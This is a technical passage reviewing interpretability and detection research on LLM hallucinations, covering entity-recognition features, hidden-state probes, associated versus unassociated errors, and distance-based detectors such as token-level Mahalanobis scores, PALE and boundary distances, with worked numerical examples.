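*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) builds on an account of factual recall by Geva and colleagues (2023). In this account, when a model continues "Barack Obama was born in the city of", its early layers collect attributes of Obama in the hidden states of his name. In the middle layers, attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, carries some of these attributes to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the attribute that completes the sentence, "Honolulu".

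If this account is right, the last token of the name is a good place to look for signs of knowledge. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that the model can reproduce a whole name from the middle-layer state of its last token when the name is frequent in the training data, but not when it is less common.

### How much a model knows about a subject

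Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested whether this state also shows how much a model knows. They gave models the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the hidden state of the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a hidden state. If $z$ is the average of the three states after rescaling, the probe computes

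$$\text{score} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z),$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target was the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. They used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each.

On new subjects, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy across six models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. Raw page views are a weak comparison, though. When Gottesman and Geva predicted the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna-13B, taking the logarithm of popularity raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.37 to 0.65, close to the probe's 0.66.

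They also tested whether the score follows changes in what a model knows. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects, one subject at a time. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the original probe's score rose by 0.18. The probe therefore doesn't just respond to fixed properties of a name, such as its spelling.

The same experiment showed that knowledge in a hidden state doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Fine-tuning on one subject made the model worse at questions about others. For 85 of these other subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, but the average score hardly changed (0.46 to 0.49). Gottesman and Geva then copied each subject's hidden states from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later processing. This raised accuracy by 0.24, almost to its original level. The later layers had been suppressing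 facts that the hidden states still contained.

The probe also gives only one score per subject. It might estimate that 55% of a model's statements about Napoleon are true, but it can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

### Features that mark a known name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for single directions in embedding space that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

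$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_j$ are the directions, and most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero for any one hidden state. A direction is active when its amount is above zero.

They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested what Google's Gemma 2 models could recall about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong; they discarded the rest. For each direction, they then calculated the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did.

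The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One is active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another is active for an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, "20 Angry Men". The second is also active for "Michael Joordan", so a typo can apparently make a famous name look unknown.

To test whether these directions affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden states of a chat model while it processed questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, so these tests show what a direction can do at high strength, not how much it normally affects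 the model. In a gentler test, they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply.

The "unknown" direction also weakened attention to the name in later layers, including in the parts of the model that extract attributes. This fits the account of recall in which little information flows from an unknown name.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. They traced which internal features influence one another and found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model decline to answer. Features for known entities suppress this circuit. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes a causal test with Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. When the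 researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model produced the claim that he played chess.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some natural hallucinations arise when this suppression happens by mistake. For example, a model might fail to decline a question about Einstein's dentist because it recognizes Einstein's name.

Detecting recognition is therefore different from detecting correctness. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a direction that separates a small Gemma chat model's right answers from its wrong ones, using only questions the model had attempted. The best direction reached an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

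### Predicting errors from the whole query

The prompt in Gottesman and Geva's test contains no question, so their score can't depend on what a user asks. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes on the last token of the full query.

Their first experiment tested whether a probe could detect novelty. They asked Llama-2-7B for details of BBC stories from 2020, which it had probably seen in training, and from 2024, after its release. The probe distinguished the two groups with 80% accuracy. The groups had similar lengths and similar embeddings from a separate sentence encoder, so they did not differ obviously in topic or form. But the probe may have learned to recognize people and events typical of 2024, which is easier than recognizing that a particular story is new.

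In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues studied hallucination in 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarization and translation. They labelled the responses automatically by combining word overlap with two measures of whether a response is consistent with the source or reference. They labelled a response only if the measures agreed, which probably removed many of the difficult cases. The probe predicted these labels with an average accuracy of 84%.

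Ji and colleagues compared the probe with the query's perplexity, a simple measure of input novelty. Perplexity was 92% accurate at turning data into text but only 50% accurate on translation, where the probe reached 77%. Unfamiliar input was therefore a useful warning on only some tasks, even though Ji and colleagues used labelled training examples to choose the threshold.

The probe didn't transfer well either. After training on question answering, it was right 73% of the time on new sets of questions and 65% of the time on translation. After training on translation, it was right on only 37.5% of question-answering examples.

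One test by Ji and colleagues weakens their interpretation of their results as a form of self-awareness. When they predicted Llama's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral-7B, instead of Llama's own, accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. Much of the signal may therefore be a property of the question, such as its general difficulty. The two models may also have learned similar facts from similar text. Ji and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed, so their results are correlational.

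### Two kinds of false answer

Cheang and colleagues developed a way to sort a model's false answers into two groups. Unassociated hallucinations occur when the model has learned nothing about the subject. For example, it may answer that a woman called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. Associated hallucinations occur when the model has learned something misleading. It may write that Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together.

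The study tested versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B without chat training on 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Each of these facts has a single answer that is hard to guess from the person's name.

For each false answer, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens couldn't draw on them, and recalculated the model's probabilities for the next token. If the probabilities hardly change, the model wasn't relying on the name. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$:

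$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}.$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. If we treat all other continuations as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.37 when the probability of "Chicago" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 because the model can't access Obama's name. It is only 0.007 when the probability of "Portland" falls from 0.3 to 0.2 without Brenda Johnston's name.

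The threshold was the average divergence for the model's correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but this share depends on the threshold. A correct answer with a below-average divergence would count as unassociated, even though the model presumably recalled it from stored information about the person. The model probably also relied on the name to some extent in some of the 7,381 unassociated errors.

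Cheang and colleagues measured people's popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that associated errors were more common for popular people, though still less common than unassociated ones. For the least popular people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%.

### How well probes detect each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. They also tested two simple measures, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the person. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

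| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the prompt's last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the probe on the prompt's last token reached 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. A measure of agreement among repeated answers showed the same pattern on both models, with AUROCs of about 0.84 and 0.62.

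Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those the name influences only weakly, so a probe that detects this influence will find them. They also checked their account by corrupting the name's hidden states directly instead of blocking attention, and this too changed correct answers and associated errors much more than unassociated ones. This gives their account some extra support, although both interventions disrupt the same flow of information.

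The sorting doesn't explain why associated errors are so hard to detect, since a probe could in principle have found some other sign that they are false. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, and that correct answers and associated errors both involve recall.

The difference also affects training. When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it on questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

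*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect confident errors of this kind. Suppose most people with a certain surname in the training data are Norwegian. A model that learns this pattern will be confident that a new person with that surname is Norwegian, whether or not that is true. In the paper's simplified mathematical setting, any learner that generalizes well picks up such correlations and becomes overconfident about some unseen facts. Hallucinations would be trivial to detect in a learner that only memorized its examples, but such a learner could hardly generalize.

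### How ignorance could look familiar

Cheang and colleagues' measurements suggest that errors a model makes when it doesn't know a fact could lie closer together than correct answers do, which would make a distance score rank those errors as familiar. This consequence for density scores is an inference, because the study tested probes and didn't compute density scores.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In LLaMA's early layers, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of the prompts' last tokens was about 0.9 within every group. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors.

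They attribute the difference to how information flows from the name. Facts about a person the model knows, such as Einstein or Darwin, push the last token's state in a direction specific to that person. If the model knows nothing about an obscure botanist such as Edith Hallam, her name changes the state less, so the state stays near whatever the rest of the sentence produces. A prompt about an unknown subject therefore looks like a typical example of its template.

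A rough calculation shows how the reference set matters. Suppose every hidden state has length one, and the average cosine similarity is 0.5 between two unassociated errors, 0.2 between two of the other answers, and 0.1 between an unassociated error and one of the other answers. The 0.1 figure is invented for this example. The average squared Euclidean distances from the mean of the reference set are then as follows.

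| Reference set | Correct answers | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, of which 60% are unassociated errors | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Correct answers only | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The errors look more familiar than the correct answers when the reference is LLaMA's actual mix of answers. Using verified answers as the reference makes the correct answers look more familiar, but this result depends on the invented figure for the similarity between the two groups. If that similarity were above 0.2, the errors would still look more familiar.

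The Mahalanobis distance (MD) rescales each direction, which could change the result. The similarities may also partly reflect the four templates, because a group of mostly birth-date prompts would look more uniform for that reason alone. A score that averages over all tokens also dilutes any effect at the last token. This dilution may be why MD was at chance on PreciseWikiQA and not below it, although that benchmark also scored the answers instead of the prompts.

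### Why a distance can miss the signal

The familiarity in these studies is mainly recognition of a subject. It appears at the last token of the subject's name, most clearly in the middle layers, and then affects the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. When the model doesn't know the answer, the whole vector at the end of the prompt changes, and it may move closer to typical vectors and so look less novel. At the name, the more likely problem is that a novelty measure over the whole vector dilutes the signal, because the signal occupies few directions.

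Ferrando and colleagues could detect known names with a single direction. Similarly, *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that a linear classifier could identify which entity a name refers to from only 20 dimensions of the early layers. This suggests that the information takes up a small part of the space.

Suppose hidden states have 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown names differ from known ones only by a shift of 4 in one entry. A probe that uses only this entry separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. If Mahalanobis distance (MD) is fitted to known names, their squared distance averages 4,096, and the shift adds $4^2=16$ for unknown names. But chance variation in the other entries gives each group's squared distance a standard deviation of about 91, so the AUROC of MD is only about 0.55. If the reference set contains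 equal numbers of known and unknown names, its mean lies halfway between the groups, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Detectors that combine distance with labelled errors are meant to recover some of this lost information. The example also shows why a probe's success is not evidence that a density score computed from the same hidden states will also work.

### Whether better probes could separate associated errors

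Studies may have failed to separate associated errors from correct answers partly because of the methods they used. Cheang and colleagues report a silhouette coefficient of only 0.002 for the two groups. This measure compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and is near 0 when the groups overlap. But like a density score, it can miss a difference between the groups. In the example with 4,096 entries, it would be about 0.001 even though a probe could separate the groups almost perfectly.

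The low AUROC of the trained probes is stronger evidence, but the best probe was trained on only 2,000 examples and used the hidden state of only one token at one layer. More examples or a combination of layers might raise its AUROC above 0.69.

How well a probe could detect errors depends on what the model has learned. If the model has associated Obama with both Honolulu and Chicago, the hidden state for his name may contain the correct birthplace even when the model writes the wrong one, as in Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuned model, and a probe might detect the conflict. If the model has learned only the link with Chicago, its hidden states may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A probe could still use general patterns, such as the model often getting politicians' birthplaces wrong, but it would then be estimating how difficult the question is.

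In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues looked for an early warning of confident errors and found none. They converted the hidden state at each layer of chat models into next-token probabilities. Whether the answer was right or wrong, the models usually settled on a token only in the last 15% or so of the layers, and the probabilities changed across layers in much the same way. However, they included only answers with a final probability of at least 0.95, which makes this similarity more likely. Their method also considers only the most probable token at each layer, so it could miss a signal that a trained probe would find.

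A stronger test would be to train probes on many more associated errors and then apply them to kinds of fact absent from the training examples. Success on a new kind of fact would be hard to explain by patterns in the questions. Given the poor transfer in Ji and colleagues' experiments, though, the probes might not succeed.

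## Detectors that combine distance with error labels, outputs or context

Density scores have mostly failed to find false answers, but several detectors published since 2025 use distances in embedding space and predict errors fairly well. Each of these detectors also uses other information, such as labels that mark known errors, the weights that produce the model's output, or the document that an answer should be based on. Their success could mean that novelty does predict errors and the older scores measured it badly, but it could also come largely from this other information.

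### Measuring each token separately

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, start with a set of prompts, the model's responses and a quality score for each response. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the good responses. On some datasets, a response has to match the reference answer exactly. On the others, it needs more than 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether one text supports another.
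2. At every layer, compute the mean and covariance of the hidden states of all tokens in those responses.
3. For a new response, compute the MD of every token at every layer, then average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Reduce these numbers to ten using principal component analysis, and fit a linear regression that predicts quality from them.

The usual density score averages the token vectors before measuring distance, which can hide unusual tokens. Suppose the reference tokens have mean 0 and variance 1 in some direction, and a response has two tokens with values 3 and −3. Their average is 0, so the usual squared distance is 0. If the distance is measured for each token first, both squared distances are 9, and their average is 9.

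Measuring tokens separately also eases two problems with the older scores. It provides more data for estimating the covariance, since a thousand responses of 20 tokens supply 20,000 vectors instead of 1,000, although tokens from the same response resemble one another. It also avoids averaging over each response, which smooths out fluctuations and can make long responses look typical.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their method on eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On six of them, they also compared density scores without the regression. The usual versions of MD, relative MD and robust density estimation mostly had a PRR near or below 0, no better than withholding answers at random. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but even there they didn't beat sequence likelihood. The weak results of Agnimo and colleagues therefore weren't limited to the models from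 2023. Token-level MD did better than the usual versions on all six datasets except SamSum, a set of chat dialogues to summarize.

Using only good responses as the reference, instead of all responses, raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions. Using all responses is closer to a pure measure of novelty, because whatever the model usually writes then counts as familiar. Much of the improvement on these datasets therefore came from information about which responses were good.

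### What the labels add

The regression uses the quality labels a second time. It can give a layer's distance a positive or negative weight, so if responses close to the reference are worse in the training data, it can fit that pattern. Good predictions from the regression therefore don't show that distant responses are more often wrong.

The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. The distances are relative MDs, and the last column comes from a regression that also uses the probability of the response. Quality is accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, and AlignScore for the other datasets.

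| Task | Dataset | Sequence likelihood | Distances with regression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | XSum | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Summarization | SamSum | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 |
| Summarization | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
| Long answers | PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| Long answers | MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| Long answers | TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
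| Long answers | GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| Reading comprehension | CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| Reading comprehension | SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Short answers | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| Multiple choice | MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

TriviaQA is the closest of these to the question about Edith Hallam's birthplace. Sequence likelihood does much better than the distances there, and adding the distances to it raises the PRR by only 0.015. The distances help much more with long medical answers and math solutions, and most on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the combination does far better than either part alone. An MMLU answer is just a letter, so its hidden state may mostly reflect the question and the options. The regression could then learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

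Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the method on single claims in long texts by Mistral-7B, which is closer to detecting factual hallucination than scoring whole responses is. Regression on the distances had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for a score based on the probabilities of the words in the claim. Combining the two gave 0.750, so the distances added a little.

The method adds 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate a response, while methods that compare repeated answers add 315% to 700%. On most datasets, a few hundred labeled examples worked almost as well as several thousand.

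### Using labels from other tasks

If the regression had learned a general relation between distance and error, it should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on 400 examples from every dataset except one, then tested it on that one. The last column shows a hybrid that combines the regression's score with sequence likelihood, instead of using likelihood as an input to the regression.

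| Dataset | Sequence likelihood | Regression with likelihood, own labels | Regression with likelihood, other datasets' labels | Hybrid, other datasets' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

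The regression did worse than likelihood alone on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA when it had no labels from those datasets. The hybrid was safer, but on three of the five datasets it was almost the same as likelihood.

The exception is MMLU, where both versions did much better than likelihood even though the training data contained no multiple-choice questions. On the same test, the PRR of a small neural network trained directly on hidden states fell from 0.481 to −0.097. Distances seem to retain useful information that a probe on raw hidden states loses. This is the study's best evidence that distance itself predicts errors, but it is strong on only one dataset, and the reference still consisted of good responses.

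### Comparing true answers with false ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, use labels more directly. Their method, PALE, has a strong language model such as Claude write a truthful answer and a hallucinated one for each question in a dataset. The prompt for the hallucinated answer includes the correct answer, so Claude knows what to avoid. A filter then discards weak examples. PALE passes the questions and answers through the model under test and fits one Gaussian to the hidden states of the truthful answers and another to those of the hallucinated ones. For a new answer with hidden state $z$, the score is

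$$s(z)=\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu_{\text{true}},\Sigma_{\text{true}})-\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu_{\text{false}},\Sigma_{\text{false}}).$$

A high score means that the answer lies closer to the hallucinated examples. (The paper's formula subtracts the distances in the opposite order but still interprets a high value as a sign of hallucination, which must be a mistake in one or the other.)

This is the formula for relative MD, with false answers in place of general web text. The replacement changes what the score measures. If the two groups have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the term $z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ appears in both distances and cancels, which leaves

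$$s(z)=2\,(\mu_{\text{false}}-\mu_{\text{true}})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z+\text{constant}.$$

The score then depends only on where $z$ lies along the direction that best separates true from false examples, not on how unusual the answer is overall.

Suppose, in one dimension, that true answers have mean 0, false answers have mean 2, and both have variance 1. An answer at 10 has squared distances of 100 from the true mean and 64 from the false mean. Its score is the difference, 36, which suggests that it is false. An answer at −10 has squared distances of 100 and 144, so its score is −44, which strongly suggests that it is true. A density score fitted to the true answers would flag both, because they are equally far from the true mean. PALE therefore measures resemblance to known errors, although how unusual an answer is can still affect its score when the two covariances differ, as PALE allows.

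The table gives PALE's AUROC before the slash and that of perplexity after it.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| OPT | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.54 |

PALE beats perplexity in eleven of the twelve cases, including all three on TriviaQA. The exception is CoQA with Llama, where it scores well below perplexity. On TruthfulQA with Llama, asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.82, which is higher than PALE's score.

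PALE also works on datasets it wasn't fitted to. With Llama, its average AUROC was 0.74 when the examples came from the same dataset as the test questions and 0.69 when they came from another. So at least some of the difference between true and false answers is shared across datasets.

One experiment comes close to separating novelty from resemblance to errors. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues fitted the method to truthful answers alone, which makes it an ordinary density score whose reference set is supposedly true answers. Fitting it to both truthful and hallucinated answers improved the AUROC by 11.7% on average over this version, and by 39.0% over a version fitted to hallucinated answers alone. If the full method's AUROC is about 0.73, the truthful-only version's would be about 0.62 or 0.66, depending on whether the gain is in percentage points or relative. Distance from true answers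 therefore carries some information about errors on this dataset. But choosing the reference answers requires knowing which ones are true, so even this version uses more than novelty.

### Distance to a different answer

The main score of Liu and colleagues, which measures the distance to a boundary between tokens, needs no labeled errors or reference texts. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has a weight vector $w_v$ and a bias $\beta_v$, and the model prefers the token with the highest value of $w_v^{\top}z+\beta_v$, where $z$ is the final hidden state. If token $a$ is in the lead, the distance that $z$ would have to move before token $c$ caught up with it is

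$$D_c(z)=\frac{(w_a-w_c)^{\top}z+\beta_a-\beta_c}{\lVert w_a-w_c\rVert}.$$

Liu and colleagues divide this by the distance of $z$ from an estimate of the mean training state. They then average the result over the most likely alternatives and over all tokens in the response. A small average suggests a hallucination.

Suppose "Norwich" has the weight vector $(1,0)$, "Derby" has $(0,1)$, and both biases are 0. A hidden state of $(3,1)$ gives "Norwich" the higher score and lies $2/\sqrt2\approx1.4$ from the decision boundary. A state of $(2.1,1.9)$ also gives "Norwich" the higher score but lies only 0.14 from the boundary, so a small change in the state could switch the output to "Derby".

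This kind of distance can differ greatly from novelty. The slang question about Einstein's birthplace may produce a hidden state unlike those of ordinary trivia questions, but the answer is still scored as safe if that state lies deep in the region for "Ulm". The plainly worded question about Hallam may produce a typical state that lies near a boundary, so its answer is scored as risky. The score would still miss errors such as a confident claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because the state would be far from any boundary.

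The score is closely related to output probability but scales differently. Its numerator is the difference between the two tokens' scores before the model converts them into probabilities, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. In the small Llama model that Liu and colleagues test, all biases are 0 and their estimate of the mean is the origin. Doubling the length of $z$ therefore doubles both the distance to the boundary and the number it is divided by, so the score stays the same, while the model's probabilities would become more extreme.

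On three reasoning tasks, the boundary score consistently beat perplexity. The table gives its AUROC first and that of perplexity second.

| Model | Commonsense questions (CSQA) | School math (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.54 |

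The algebra test has only 254 questions, so some of the smaller differences on it could be due to chance. For the two smaller models, Liu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose how many alternatives to average over, but this had little effect. On CSQA with the Llama model, it raised the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.69.

Most of these errors come from faulty reasoning rather than incorrect recall. On the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, the boundary score reached 0.68 and perplexity reached 0.64. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. A short answer such as "Norwich" provides only one or two hidden states to average over, compared with dozens for a written solution to a math problem.

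### Distance between an answer and its prompt

The distance between a response and its prompt has given opposite results in two versions of the same study. The first, *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev, 2025), found that hallucinated responses lie closer to their prompts than supported ones do. The later version, *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, treats a large distance as the sign of hallucination.

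The first version measures the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two groups of points. In its simplest form here, if $p$ and $p'$ are hidden states of different prompt tokens and $r$ and $r'$ are those of different response tokens, it equals

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert p-r\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert p-p'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert r-r'\rVert ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs. Suppose the prompt has states 0 and 2 and the response has 5 and 7. The average distance between the groups is 5 and the distance within each is 2, so the discrepancy is $10-2-2=6$. If the response had states 3 and 5 instead, it would be 2.

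Oblovatny and colleagues expected hallucinated responses to be further away, but found that they were closer. They suggested that hallucination comes from "lazy" generation, in which the model rephrases the prompt without doing the work needed for a correct answer. As support, they showed that hallucinated and supported responses copy the wording of their contexts to a similar extent. But similar copying would lead to similar distances, so it doesn't explain why hallucinated responses were closer. They also did not measure how much work the model was doing.

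The Mistral-7B results in the two versions are hard to reconcile. The first version's results come from the method without further training of the distance.

| Version | Sign of hallucination | SQuAD | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Small distance | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Later | Large distance | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The two versions must measure different things, because otherwise reversing the direction would have turned the AUROC of 0.97 on SQuAD into 0.03. The later version's abstract doesn't mention the reversal, but the way the first version chose its measurements suggests a likely explanation.

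The hidden states came from attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer, and Mistral-7B has 1,024 of them. Oblovatny and colleagues ranked the heads by how well a *small* distance predicted hallucination on labeled examples, and kept at most six. If hallucinated responses are closer to the prompt in some heads and further away in others, this search will find the heads where they are closer. A search for the opposite pattern could find different heads that work almost as well. Both results would then be true of the selected heads, but not of hidden states in general. The later version's adjustment for sequence length could also have contributed to the change.

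Other results suggest that the choice of heads matters. When Oblovatny and colleagues used whole layers instead of selected heads, the AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.926 to 0.578 for Mistral and from 0.886 to 0.614 for Llama-2-7B. Reporting the AUROC of every head, with the direction fixed in advance, would show whether one pattern is more common.

The first version also trained a neural network to make distances small for hallucinated responses and large for supported ones. This raised Mistral's AUROC on RAGTruth questions from 0.772 to 0.865, but the smaller distances for hallucinated responses can't count as a finding because the network was trained to produce them.

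Even if the direction were settled, this distance wouldn't measure input novelty, because a response can be close to an unusual prompt or far from an ordinary one.

### Isolating the share due to novelty

The detectors obtain their signal from different sources.

| Detector | What it measures distance from | Information beyond novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level MD with regression | Tokens in good responses | Quality labels, and output probability in the strongest versions |
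| PALE | True answers and false answers | Examples of both kinds |
| Boundary score | The point where another token would take the lead | The weights that turn hidden states into output |
| Prompt–response distance | The prompt and its passage | The source of the answer, and labels for choosing attention heads |

None of them scores the prompt alone, so their success isn't direct evidence that unfamiliar prompts lead to false answers. An experimenter could find out how much novelty contributes by building up a detector in stages and testing each on the same questions:

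1. Use sequence likelihood alone.
2. Add the token-level distance of the prompt from a random sample of other prompts, at a layer chosen in advance. Allow the distance only to raise the predicted risk.
3. Replace the random sample with an equally large sample of prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Let a regression choose the layers and the direction of the effect.

The gain from stage 1 to stage 2 is the part due to novelty, because the stage 2 distance uses no information about which answers were right. Later gains come from the labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared a reference set of all responses with one of only good responses. This resembles the change from stage 2 to stage 3, but they scored responses and left out likelihood.

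On MedQUAD, for example, likelihood had a PRR of 0.356 and the full regression reached 0.575, a gain of 0.22. Novelty would account for only about 0.01 of that gain if stage 2 reached 0.37, but for most of it if stage 2 reached 0.55. The experimenter should run the test both within single datasets and on a mixture of them, because a distance that only separates datasets could look useful on the mixture.
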